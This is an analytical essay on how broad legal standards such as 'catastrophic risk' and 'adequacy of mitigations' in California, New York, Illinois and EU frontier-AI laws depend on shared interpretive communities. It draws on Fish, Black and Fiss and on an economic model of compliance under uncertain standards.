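# Shared interpretive communities and principles-based regulation of frontier AI

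## Broad standards in the laws on frontier AI

Principles-based regulation governs an industry mainly through broadly worded duties, such as a duty to treat customers fairly, and leaves each firm to work out how to meet them. Lawmakers now use such wording for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws whose main duties depend on phrases like "catastrophic risk", "systemic risk" and "adequacy of mitigations". Regulatory scholars, above all the British lawyer Julia Black, argue that such phrases guide conduct only if the people who apply them interpret them in the same way. People who share an interpretation in this way are called an interpretive community. How much this matters for AI depends on what the laws contain and how much their drafters left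 open to interpretation.

### Three ways to write a rule

In *Principles based regulation*, a lecture about the Financial Services Authority (then Britain's financial regulator), Black (2007) gave three versions of a requirement that brokers carry out customers' orders promptly. As a bright-line rule, it has a single precise test: the firm must execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. As a principle, it is a duty to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly". As a detailed rule, it keeps the one-day deadline but adds conditions, such as who counts as a customer, what counts as an order, and when the firm may execute an order over a longer period.

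The bright-line rule is simple to apply, but it easily produces bad results. Some small orders are better for the customer if the broker spreads them over several days, and a broker who wants to escape the deadline can combine orders until they pass 10,000 securities. Black calls this kind of avoidance "creative compliance", which means keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The detailed rule can fit its purpose better if the drafter picked the right conditions, but any list has gaps to exploit, and the firm has far more to check. The principle leaves much less to exploit, since a broker cannot defend a plainly unfair delay by pointing out that the order was for 10,001 securities.

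Black rates the three as follows.

| Kind of rule | Ease of application | Fit with purpose | Certainty | Room for evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | High | Low | High | High |
| Principle | Depends | High | Depends | Low |
| Detailed rule | Low | High | High | High |

In Black's table, the entries for a principle's ease of application and its certainty are both "depends". A principle looks easy to apply because it has only one condition, but working out what is fair may take as many considerations as the detailed rule lists. Its certainty depends on whether the firm, the regulator and any court agree on what "due regard" and "fairly" mean. Black comments that a rule can have at most two of the three virtues of ease, certainty and fit. Read literally, though, her table would allow a principle to have all three if it proved both easy to apply and certain. That would be very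 useful to a legislature, but it would require the principle's readers to agree on what it means.

Principles also have a drawback for regulators. Black notes that a supervisor can point a sceptical firm to a detailed rule, whereas the meaning of a principle is always open to debate.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. The enacted text mixes all three kinds of rule (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

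The law uses bright-line thresholds to define which developers it covers. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer whose annual gross revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million. Computing power is a proxy for dangerous capability, so the computing threshold can diverge from its purpose in the way Black describes. The legislature seems to have expected this. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, considering how simply and how early a firm can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. The department does not have to do the same for the definition of catastrophic risk.

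That definition is where the difficulty starts. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of the following:

- giving expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
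- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The numbers in this definition set how large the harm must be, but not how likely. Suppose a developer's specialists estimate a one in 10,000 chance per year that its model will help someone kill more than 50 people with a pathogen. The harm is large enough, but two careful readers could disagree about whether the risk is "material", and nothing in the definition would settle the matter. The terms "expert-level" and "meaningful" raise similar problems, as does the exception for information already public in "substantially similar form". The definition is therefore a set of principles in the form of a detailed rule, and other parts of the statute that rely on it have the same problem. For example,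 one kind of reportable "critical safety incident" is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".

The main duty SB 53 places on a large developer is to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". This is the statute's name for a safety framework, a document on how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of third parties to test both, and the review of the "adequacy of mitigations" before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house.

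SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations and then to do what it described, but no clause requires the mitigations to be adequate. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document, making a materially false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises "robust" safeguards in its framework has therefore set itself a broad standard. Enforcers must interpret such wording as well as the legislature's, and the developer's wording may matter more in practice.

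New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), barred a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law closely tracks California's statute in many respects, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

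The amendments supplied only part of the missing specificity. They removed the broadest duty in the bill, the ban on creating an unreasonable risk. But the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the phrase "foreseeable and material". Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that the amendments also removed two tests of causation, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor". The new wording is arguably vaguer on causation than the old, because lawyers have long used tests like these in ordinary injury cases.

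What New York does have, and California mostly lacks, is an official who can fill the words in later. The amended act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, with power to adopt rules that implement the statute. In California the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has a much narrower power: it can designate federal incident-reporting standards as a substitute for the state's own. New York's reporting duty is also tighter. A developer has 72 hours from the point at which it knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, against 15 days from discovery in California. (A precise deadline does not help much if people disagree about when the clock started.)

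California's law requires developers to describe how they "approach" the ten matters, while New York's requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference, but says "handle" could modestly signal that developers must show what they do in practice, not just describe their process.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the shared definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten headings for a framework. Its main addition is that each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first audit mandate of its kind in the United States. The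 act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and must describe any "material deviations". This could mean judging whether the mitigations are good enough, or only whether the developer reviewed them as it said it would. The narrower reading seems closer to the text, because the audit covers compliance with the section, which requires the developer to follow a framework but not to reach a given level of safety. An ambitious auditor might still adopt the broader reading.

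### The European Union, and Congress

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes more direct duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers must evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Mitigation and adequate security are therefore duties in themselves, not just topics for the developer to cover in a document. The definition of systemic risk is also looser than the American definition of catastrophic risk. It requires a "significant impact" on the Union market, including through reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but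 sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to set its own criteria for when a systemic risk is "acceptable", to justify them, and to go ahead with a model only if the risks meet them. So the Code, too, lets the developer interpret its central term first, but here the European Commission can then contest that interpretation. Under the Act's timetable, the duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

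The United States has no federal counterpart. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on December 2 that states were still acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, dates from July 2026. Its original text barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk disclosure, external audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that in November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, outlined a revision that would let state laws stand where they are more protective than the bill. Someone would then have to decide which of two safety laws protects people more, which is a very broad standard.

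The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Phrase | Where it stands | Definition | Who must apply it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" (a "foreseeable and material risk") | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Yes, with figures for the size of the harm but none for its likelihood | Developer; third-party evaluator or auditor; Attorney General and courts | In force in California; New York and Illinois from January 1, 2027 |
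| "Adequacy of mitigations" | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | None | Large developer, through its own framework; then as above | In force in California; New York from January 1, 2027; Illinois from January 1, 2028 |
| "Reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred | Amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | None | Developer, within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| "Substantially complied" | SB 315 | None | Independent auditor | From January 1, 2028 |
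| "Unreasonable risk of critical harm" | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | For "critical harm", not for "unreasonable" | Large developer, before deployment | Repealed by the 2026 amendments |
| "Systemic risk" | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, in general words | Provider; European Commission | In force |
| "Adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | EU AI Act, Article 55 | None | Provider; European Commission | In force |
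| "Acceptable" systemic risk | EU Code of Practice | Each signatory sets its own criteria | Signatory; European Commission | Voluntary, in use |
| "More protective" state laws | FRONTIER Act, as its sponsor proposes to revise it | Revised text not yet public | Presumably the courts | Proposed |

### Who has to read these words

Developers are the first to interpret these standards, and much of the time they are the only ones. A developer decides whether a risk is material, where its thresholds lie and whether its safeguards suffice, usually before anyone outside has seen the model. Interpretations can also differ within a developer. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report, with reasonable cause, a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer may therefore have to interpret the statute differently from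 her employer and act on that interpretation.

Evaluators are the bodies that test a model or review a developer's claims about its safety. Their role varies considerably between laws. In California and New York, a large developer chooses how much outside scrutiny to have, but must describe how it uses third parties and disclose how far they took part in assessing a given model. Latham & Watkins call this a "self-described policy commitment". The European Code expects independent external evaluators in many cases, with exceptions. Only the Illinois statute requires an outsider's verdict, and it is unclear where the auditors will come from. Latham & Watkins warn that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. If the first auditors come from both professions, they will draw on different training when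 they interpret the word "substantially".

Enforcers are the public authorities and courts that can find a breach. In California, New York and Illinois, the Attorney General brings the civil action and a judge decides it. Penalties in New York and Illinois can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Other agencies do most of the routine reading: the Office of Emergency Services in California, the new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office supervises, and the Court of Justice can review a fine.

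It is unclear how much these authorities will see. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that compliance in California will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That is a little harsh, since developers must also file incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, though they write these documents themselves. An enforcer may not have to decide what "material" means until something has gone wrong, several years after a developer's safety team settled on its own answer.

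So do developers, evaluators and enforcers read these words alike, and must they?

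## What an interpretive community is

The term "interpretive community" comes from literary criticism. In the 1970s, critics were arguing over whether a poem's meaning lies in the words or in the reader. Stanley Fish, an American critic who later taught law, thought the question was badly posed because readers always come to a text with some training in how to read it. In *Interpreting the Variorum* (1976), he wrote of "a community made up of those who share interpretive strategies", an idea he developed in his book *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980).

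### Fish's blackboard

In the summer of 1971, Fish taught two classes in the same room in Buffalo, New York. The first class, on linguistics and criticism, left a reading assignment on the blackboard, a column of scholars' surnames: Jacobs-Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes and Ohman, the last with a question mark because Fish had forgotten how to spell it. Fish drew a frame around the list and wrote "p. 43" above it. He then told the second class, which was studying seventeenth-century English religious poetry, that the list was a poem of the kind they had been reading.

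The students began interpreting at once. They took Jacobs as a reference to Jacob's ladder. Rosenbaum is German for "rose tree", which suggested the Virgin Mary, and Thorne suggested the crown of thorns. Levin could mean the priestly tribe of Levi or the unleavened bread of the Exodus. One student counted the letters and found that the most prominent were S, O and N.

Fish concluded that the students found poetic features because they already believed they were looking at a poem, not the other way round. They looked for the symbols and unifying purpose they had learned to expect in poems, and they found them. This is why he describes the shared strategies as "not for reading (in the conventional sense) but for writing texts" (quoted in Literariness, *Key Theories of Stanley Fish*, 2018). In another passage from the 1980 book, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Interpretive Community*, he argues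 that different readers agree because they belong to the same community, and that one reader interprets differently on different occasions because that reader belongs to several.

The story is an anecdote about one class, whose teacher had told the students what they were looking at. The students also did not fully agree. They offered three interpretations of Ohman ("omen", "Oh Man" and "amen"), and the first to speak could not decide whether the list was shaped like a cross or an altar. They shared a method of interpretation more than a set of answers. That may be enough for a poetry class, but a developer needs to know whether its safeguards are "adequate".

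Fish sets a fairly demanding test for membership. In the interview *Stanley Fish*, he told Parker that members have been educated and initiated into a practice, after which they see their workplace as already organised. Students entering a classroom, for example, do not ask what the blackboard is for. He said a shared viewpoint or interest is not enough, so *Star Wars* fans do not qualify. By this test, people who all worry about catastrophic risk from AI do not yet form an interpretive community for the phrase "catastrophic risk".

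### Can a text constrain its readers?

If readers create the features of a text, the text seems unable to rule out any interpretation, which would be a serious problem for law. In 1982, the constitutional scholar Sanford Levinson drew roughly this conclusion, citing Fish among others. He argued that language is unavoidably ambiguous, so nothing can stop a judge from interpreting the Constitution to suit his own purposes. Fish (2022) recalls in *The Theory Debates of the 1980s* that almost everyone objected, including Fish himself.

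Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, accepted that judges bring something of their own to a text, but he feared that law would slide into nihilism if nothing constrained them. He proposed that "disciplining rules" constrain them. These are professional norms about which materials are relevant to an interpretation and how much weight each should have, along with norms of conduct, such as staying independent of the parties and giving reasons that would apply to everyone. Fiss defines the interpretive community as the legal interpreters who accept these rules as authoritative (Mautner 2007, *Colloquium on Owen Fiss' "Objectivity and Interpretation" and "Judging as a Practice"*).

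Fish replied that no judge needs reminding of such rules. Someone who had to look up whether to be independent of the parties would no longer understand what a judge is. In his view, judges are constrained by the training that makes them judges, and the constraint need not come from the text or a separate set of rules. He also argued that people always encounter words in a particular situation, so a word's dictionary meanings are never all open to them.

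Fiss answered that Fish leaves out how judges sometimes deliberately weigh the alternatives. Fish accepts that judges do this, but says they do it using the cases and categories of their own profession. Mautner agrees with Fish about how lawyers usually work, and with Fiss about the importance of reflection.

Fish's reply is persuasive for judges, who belong to what he calls a "well-developed practice", but it is much less reassuring where the practice is new, because people there have little common training to constrain them. His blackboard story also suggests that words matter more than he allows. The students found a religious meaning for every name except Hayes, an exception Fish mentions and then sets aside. If shared strategies could make any text mean anything, Hayes should have been no harder to interpret than Thorne. The wording of a law also seems to limit how people can read it,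 though some words limit them far more than others. SB 53's figure of $1 billion in property damage, for example, leaves much less room for argument than the word "material".

### Black's version

Julia Black brought the idea into the study of regulation in her book *Rules and Regulators* (1997) and her article "Talking about Regulation" (1998). She was interested in what makes a rule certain. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008), she argues that precision does so only up to a point, contrary to what lawyers often assume, because a very detailed rule is easier to apply inconsistently. In her view, precise rules depend on a shared understanding for their certainty, just as principles do.

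This claim is more modest than Fish's. Black says that fairly precise wording can help people reach a shared understanding, so she does not need to hold that readers create the text. Fish also had in mind a single profession whose members have had similar training, whereas Black's communities include firms, officials and advisers who may have had no training in common and have to develop a shared interpretation by dealing with one another. *Regulatory Conversations* (Black, 2002) therefore proposed studying the communication between everyone involved in regulation. Black uses "regulatory conversation" to mean a repeated, reasoned exchange about what a rule requires in particular circumstances.

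In regulation, an interpretive community is a group of people who interpret a text alike because they share assumptions about its purpose, its standard cases and what counts as a good argument about it. For example, members might agree that a broker's duty to treat customers fairly exists to protect people who know less than the broker does. They would share standard cases, such as a broker who delays a customer's order so that he can trade first for himself. They would also agree on which defences deserve a hearing. They might consider the defence that the delay got the customer a better price, but not the defence that every other broker does the same.

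People who share a purpose can still disagree about arguments. *Regulatory Interpretation* (2010) contrasts two accounts of how people interpret regulation. On the conversational account, they try to understand what the other party meant, as people do when they talk. On the constructive account, which draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, they look for the interpretation that makes the best sense of the rules as a whole. An official's letter explaining what the agency meant would be strong evidence on the first account and much weaker on the second.

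### The 10% rule on London's junior market

Black's main example of an interpretive community is the Alternative Investment Market (AIM), the London Stock Exchange's junior market. Many of its rules are principles, such as the requirement to have "appropriate" corporate governance. To join and stay on the market, a company must have a nominated adviser, or "Nomad", whose job is to guide it on what the rules mean in its case.

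When Black was writing, the AIM rules did not specify how much of a company's share capital had to be available to the public. The exchange's rule of thumb was at least 10%, and people who worked in the market knew this. Advisers, companies and the exchange had built up such understandings over many dealings with one another, so an experienced Nomad would have known more than an outsider with the rulebook and a good lawyer.

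Outsiders upset this when they arrived. They did not know the unwritten understandings and needed some of them in writing, so the exchange issued clarifications when it restated its rules in 2007. Black concludes that interpretive communities are vulnerable to newcomers, although she thinks the network around AIM stayed more or less intact.

Once everyone in the example takes the general rule to mean "10%", it has become an unwritten bright-line rule. Black acknowledges this and says such a regime can in places be almost indistinguishable from one of detailed rules. An unwritten rule may be worse for a newcomer, who could at least look up a written one.

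It is also unclear how much the advisers shared beyond the number. The 10% was the exchange's own rule of thumb, and a Nomad might only have memorised it. Suppose a very large company wants to offer only 8% of its shares, but this 8% is worth more than most companies on the market. A Nomad who knows only the number will say no, while one who believes the number is there to make sure enough shares can trade will see an argument for an exception, and may be able to predict whether the exchange will accept it. If that is the number's purpose, only the second Nomad shares the exchange's interpretation.

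### Obedience, trust and expertise

Obedience to one party can therefore look the same as a shared interpretation, at least in ordinary cases. Legal systems rely heavily on obedience. Levinson quotes Fiss's observation that the highest court's rulings can settle disputes that might otherwise divide an interpretive community, so that the judge "speaks with the authority of the Pope". Black similarly notes that a regulator enforcing a principle relies on firms to accept its authority to say what the principle means. But a ruling settles one dispute, and people then have to decide which later cases resemble it. If they cannot do this without asking the authority again, they are obeying it and do not yet share its interpretation. *Regulatory Conversations* emphasises that language is closely tied to power and can establish one group's orthodoxy, so it can be hard for an outsider to tell agreement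 from submission.

Mutual trust is also different from a shared interpretive community, although Black considers it essential to principles-based regulation. A firm trusts its regulator if it expects the regulator to act predictably and in good faith. A firm with this trust can still be wrong about what the regulator thinks "fair" means. Conversely, opposing lawyers may not trust each other, yet both can predict how the judge will interpret a clause.

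The political scientist Peter Haas popularized another term, "epistemic community", for a network of experts who share causal beliefs, tests for whether a claim is valid, and a policy goal. An epistemic community forms mainly around knowledge of a subject, whereas an interpretive community forms around a text. Virologists might agree on how dangerous a pathogen is without sharing a view of when a risk becomes "material", which a group of lawyers might agree on without knowing anything about viruses.

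Fish's idea is closest to the "community of practice", Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's term for people who learn a craft by doing it together. Fish's students were learning a craft, but a group can be one kind of community without being the other. A team that learns together how to provoke dangerous answers from AI models may never need to interpret a statute, and two lawyers who have never met can interpret a contract in the same way.

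### Lawyers and regulators

A single regime can contain several interpretive communities. *Decentring Regulation* (Black, 2001) draws on theories in which organisations see the world through their own cognitive frames, and Black's later work applies a similar idea to lawyers and regulators. Both interpret rules that have legal force, but in different ways.

Lawyers in the common-law tradition have historically interpreted contracts formally and literally, with little regard for consequences, and they rely on canons of interpretation that courts developed over centuries. Regulators start from the purpose of a rule and consider the consequences of each possible interpretation. They do not necessarily feel bound by precedent, and they may bring a case partly to make an example of a firm. Black admits that she is describing types. Many regulators are lawyers, and some lawyers in private practice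 easily reason like regulators.

Black describes a case that shows how much the two approaches can differ. Five traders at Citigroup's London office wrote a program that placed sell orders for government bonds on several European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades forced at least one market to close. Nobody had imagined this strategy, so no specific rule prohibited it. In 2005 the Financial Services Authority still fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit for breaching two principles, one on due care and diligence and one on responsible organisation and risk management. Black uses the case to show how principles make up for rule-makers' limited foresight. It also shows why principles worry lawyers, since anyone who had searched the rulebook for a specific prohibition would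 have found none.

Lawyers advise on uncertain law all the time, so Black does not think uncertainty alone explains their dislike of principles. Lawyers know how courts reason and can draft documents with that in mind, but a regulator's reasoning is less constrained. Black also sees a political dispute about how much power regulators should have. She suggests that lawyers might object less to principles if the courts enforced them, but that regulators and senior managers would then object more.

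It therefore matters who has the final say. The Financial Services Authority had strong enforcement powers of its own, and the courts played little part. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General has to persuade a judge. Developers and the state agency that receives their incident reports could spend years agreeing on what "material" means, and a judge trained in a different way of reading might not adopt their interpretation.

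### Words, facts and values

People can interpret a standard the same way and still reach different verdicts under it. Suppose two evaluators test a model and disagree about whether it gives what SB 53 calls "expert-level assistance" in making a biological weapon. They may disagree about the facts, such as whether the model's instructions would work in a laboratory. Or they may agree that the instructions would work but disagree about what "expert" means, because one counts any biology graduate and the other counts only a specialist with years of relevant experience.

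They could also agree on all of this and still disagree about values. One of them might think that the model's benefits to medical research justify releasing it despite the danger, while the other does not. That disagreement does not affect whether the assistance is "expert-level". Values are much harder to separate from the meaning of "unreasonable" or "adequate", because readers have to judge how much risk is too much in order to apply those words. People who weigh risks and benefits differently will apply them differently, so a community has to share some priorities as well as some vocabulary to interpret them alike.

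Two evaluators can find out what their dispute is about by first looking at the same evidence. If they still disagree, they can each say what they think the developer should do, without using the contested word. If they then agree, the dispute was about the word; if they don't, it is probably about values. A dispute about a word can still be expensive, since a penalty may depend on whether the word applies. Sharing an interpretation helps most with disagreements over words. It doesn't settle factual questions, such as whether a set of laboratory instructions works.

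### Same rules, different verdicts

Mautner gives three examples from Israel in which judges could share the same legal culture, act in good faith and still reach opposite conclusions. In one, Orthodox Jews asked a court to stop an interview they had given from being broadcast on the Sabbath. One judge could give priority to freedom of speech, and another to freedom of religion. He says the same could happen over whether to allow a Playboy television channel, or whether the state may exclude Arab citizens from state land. He thinks this is true of all the interesting cases, and that litigants are therefore right to see the outcome as partly luck.

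Fiss partly anticipated the point by distinguishing an objective interpretation from a correct one. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation, and in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) it rejected segregation in public schools. Fiss thought both decisions might be objective, because the judges followed the profession's rules, but that only *Brown* was correct. Mautner replies that in hard cases the rules often allow two opposite answers and offer no way to tell which is correct.

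His argument shows that belonging to the same community does not guarantee a shared reading, meaning enough agreement about which cases fall under a phrase for people to predict each other's judgements. It does not show that interpretive communities are useless, because courts, especially higher courts, mostly see the cases that people could not settle among themselves, and those cases are a poor guide to how often lawyers agree. Members can have a shared reading for ordinary cases and lack one for hard cases. Agreeing on a definition does not help much. Readers of SB 53, for example, all have the same definition of catastrophic risk, but no standard case they can use to judge how likely the harm must be to qualify.

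Conversely, people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose two reviewers have judged a developer's safeguards adequate for nine models in a row. The first approves because the safeguards have blocked nearly every attempt at misuse, and the second because the developer followed its published framework. They do not form an interpretive community on the definition above, because they have different ideas of what the word "adequate" is for. This difference doesn't affect the developer while the reviewers agree. But if the developer follows its framework to the letter for a tenth model and users get past the safeguards within a week, the first reviewer has reason to reject the safeguards while the second still has reason to approve them.

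## The argument that principles need a shared reading

Ford, in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010), argues that an interpretive community of firms, regulators and others is fundamental to principles-based regulation. Ford, a Canadian law professor, was defending the approach after the crisis had turned some policymakers against it. Black comes close to the same view, though she puts more weight on mutual trust and predictable enforcement when she lists what the approach needs. Neither of them sets out the argument step by step, but their work supplies five premises:

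1. General words do not settle how they apply to particular cases.
2. A norm is certain when people share an understanding of it, however precise or vague its wording.
3. Without a shared understanding, firms bear interpretive risk, the risk of reading a norm in good faith and finding that the regulator reads it differently.
4. Firms respond to this risk by doing too much, by doing too little, or by demanding detailed rules.
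5. The principle therefore fails to guide conduct or turns into a set of rules.

If all five claims hold, principles need a shared reading. But some are stronger than others, and assessing the claim about how firms respond requires some arithmetic.

### Do words settle anything?

Broad words settle some cases. A broker who trades ahead of a customer has treated that customer unfairly on almost anyone's reading. A developer that never looks at its safeguards before releasing a model has plainly not reviewed their adequacy. The premise that general words don't settle particular cases is true only of less obvious ones, so its importance depends on how many of a firm's decisions are less obvious. For frontier AI the share is probably large, because most developers will do something about safety and the dispute will be about whether they did enough.

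Precise rules share this weakness to a lesser degree. Black calls any rule a "best guess" about the future, because its drafter cannot foresee every situation where people will apply it.

She uses a term from contract law to show that certainty depends on the reader. A promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call "consideration". A lawyer who reads that word knows what it requires, but a layperson does not.

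But Ford weakens the premise by conceding that rules are more certain than principles unless regulators and firms keep working out together what the principles mean. Precision and shared understanding are therefore partial substitutes, and a legislature without an interpretive community to rely on can still get some certainty by writing a specific number into the law.

Even a numerical rule depends on agreement about how to apply it. People who know nothing about AI can apply SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold because accountants already agree on how to count revenue. It is much less clear which profession could settle what counts as a "material" risk that a model will help someone release a pathogen. So precise wording is not enough to make a rule certain, and a vaguely worded rule can still be certain if its readers agree on what it means. Research on nursing-home inspectors suggests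 that people sometimes apply broad standards more consistently than detailed ones.

### Certainty and predictability

Black distinguishes certainty from predictability, which firms tend to confuse when they complain about principles. Certainty depends on a shared understanding of the norm, while predictability depends on the regulator responding to similar situations in similar ways, so that a firm knows what will happen if it gets the norm wrong.

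A regime can have certainty without predictability, or the reverse. A broker and the regulator might agree that a certain delay was unfair, while the broker doesn't know whether to expect a warning letter or a large fine. Or they might disagree about the delay, while the broker knows that the regulator never fines a firm for an honest and reasonable mistake. Black thinks complaints about uncertainty are often really about predictability. In her view, firms can accept some uncertainty if the regulator allows them a "margin of appreciation", or room to construct a reasonable interpretation and act on it.

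Interpretive risk depends on how likely the regulator is to disagree with the firm and on what the regulator does when it disagrees. A shared reading makes disagreement less likely, but the argument leaves out that regulators can also reduce the risk by being predictably lenient when they disagree. The Financial Services Authority's handbook contained some leniency of this kind, since the regulator had to show that a firm was at fault before it could punish a breach of a principle.

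Britain's pensions scandal shows the interpretive risk firms face without that reassurance. Firms had mis-sold pensions for years while regulators took no action. The Securities and Investments Board, the Authority's predecessor, then made firms review their past sales, relying on broadly worded duties to know the customer and recommend suitable products. Black recounts that critics accused the Board of acting retrospectively. It is hard to feel very sorry for firms that had sold unsuitable products, but a firm that took the regulator's silence for agreement would have been badly wrong.

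### What a firm does when the standard is uncertain

Economists usually trace the analysis of this problem to Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). The two had already set out the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. In their model, a firm chooses its conduct before it learns where a court will set the legal standard. It knows only how likely each possible standard is, and it cares only about its expected profit. They measure harmful activity, such as the risk that a railway's sparks will set fire to neighbouring fields, but the same reasoning applies to spending on safeguards.

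Let *x* be what a developer spends on safeguards, in millions of dollars. Let *K* be the penalty if an enforcer judges the safeguards inadequate, and let *q*(*x*) be the chance of that judgement when the developer spends *x*. The developer chooses *x* to minimise

*x* + *K* × *q*(*x*).

Suppose the penalty is 60 and everyone knows that the enforcer requires the developer to spend exactly 40. The developer spends 40, because spending nothing would mean paying the penalty of 60.

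Now suppose the required level could be anywhere from 30 to 50, with each value equally likely. If the developer spends 40, it has a 50% chance of paying the penalty of 60, so its expected cost is 40 + 30 = 70. Within this range, each extra million it spends reduces the chance of a penalty by 5 percentage points, which saves 3 million on average. The developer therefore spends 50, which removes the risk.

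If the required level could be anywhere from 0 to 80 million, each extra million the developer spends reduces the chance of a penalty by only one eightieth. This lowers the expected penalty by 60/80 = 0.75 million, which is less than the million spent, so the developer spends nothing and accepts the penalty.

| Penalty | Required level | Developer spends | Its expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
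| 60 | Exactly 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 21 to 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 60 | 19 to 61 | 0 | 60 |
| 60 | 0 to 80 | 0 | 60 |
| 100 | 0 to 80 | 80 | 80 |

The average required level is 40 in every row of the table, so an enforcer whose errors are equally likely in both directions can still distort behaviour badly. Calfee and Craswell also found that over-compliance can be likely even when the possible standards are spread evenly around the best level. In the table, the developer spends more on safeguards as uncertainty grows, until the range reaches 21 to 59. If uncertainty increases slightly beyond that, the developer gives up altogether.

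A higher penalty does not solve the problem. With the widest range, raising the penalty from 60 to 100 makes the developer go from spending nothing to spending 80, twice the average requirement. No fixed penalty in this simple example gives the developer a reason to stop at exactly 40. Economists often recommend multiplying a penalty to make up for a low chance of punishment. Calfee and Craswell show that the right multiplier for a fixed fine depends instead on how quickly the chance of punishment changes with the firm's conduct, which a legislature will rarely know.

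The effect of uncertainty depends on the form of the penalty as well. Firms over-comply because falling just short of the standard is so expensive. Calfee and Craswell also consider a rule under which a firm pays only for the extra harm its shortfall caused, so a tiny shortfall costs almost nothing. Under that rule, uncertainty leads only to under-compliance.

The sudden jumps in the table come from assuming that each million spent reduces risk by the same amount and that all the required levels are equally likely. In Calfee and Craswell's model, the benefits and harms of an activity follow curves, so a firm can settle at an intermediate level. Real developers also care about their reputations, and many of their employees care about safety for its own sake. The model in the table is therefore better evidence that uncertainty can move firms in either direction than of how far it moves them.

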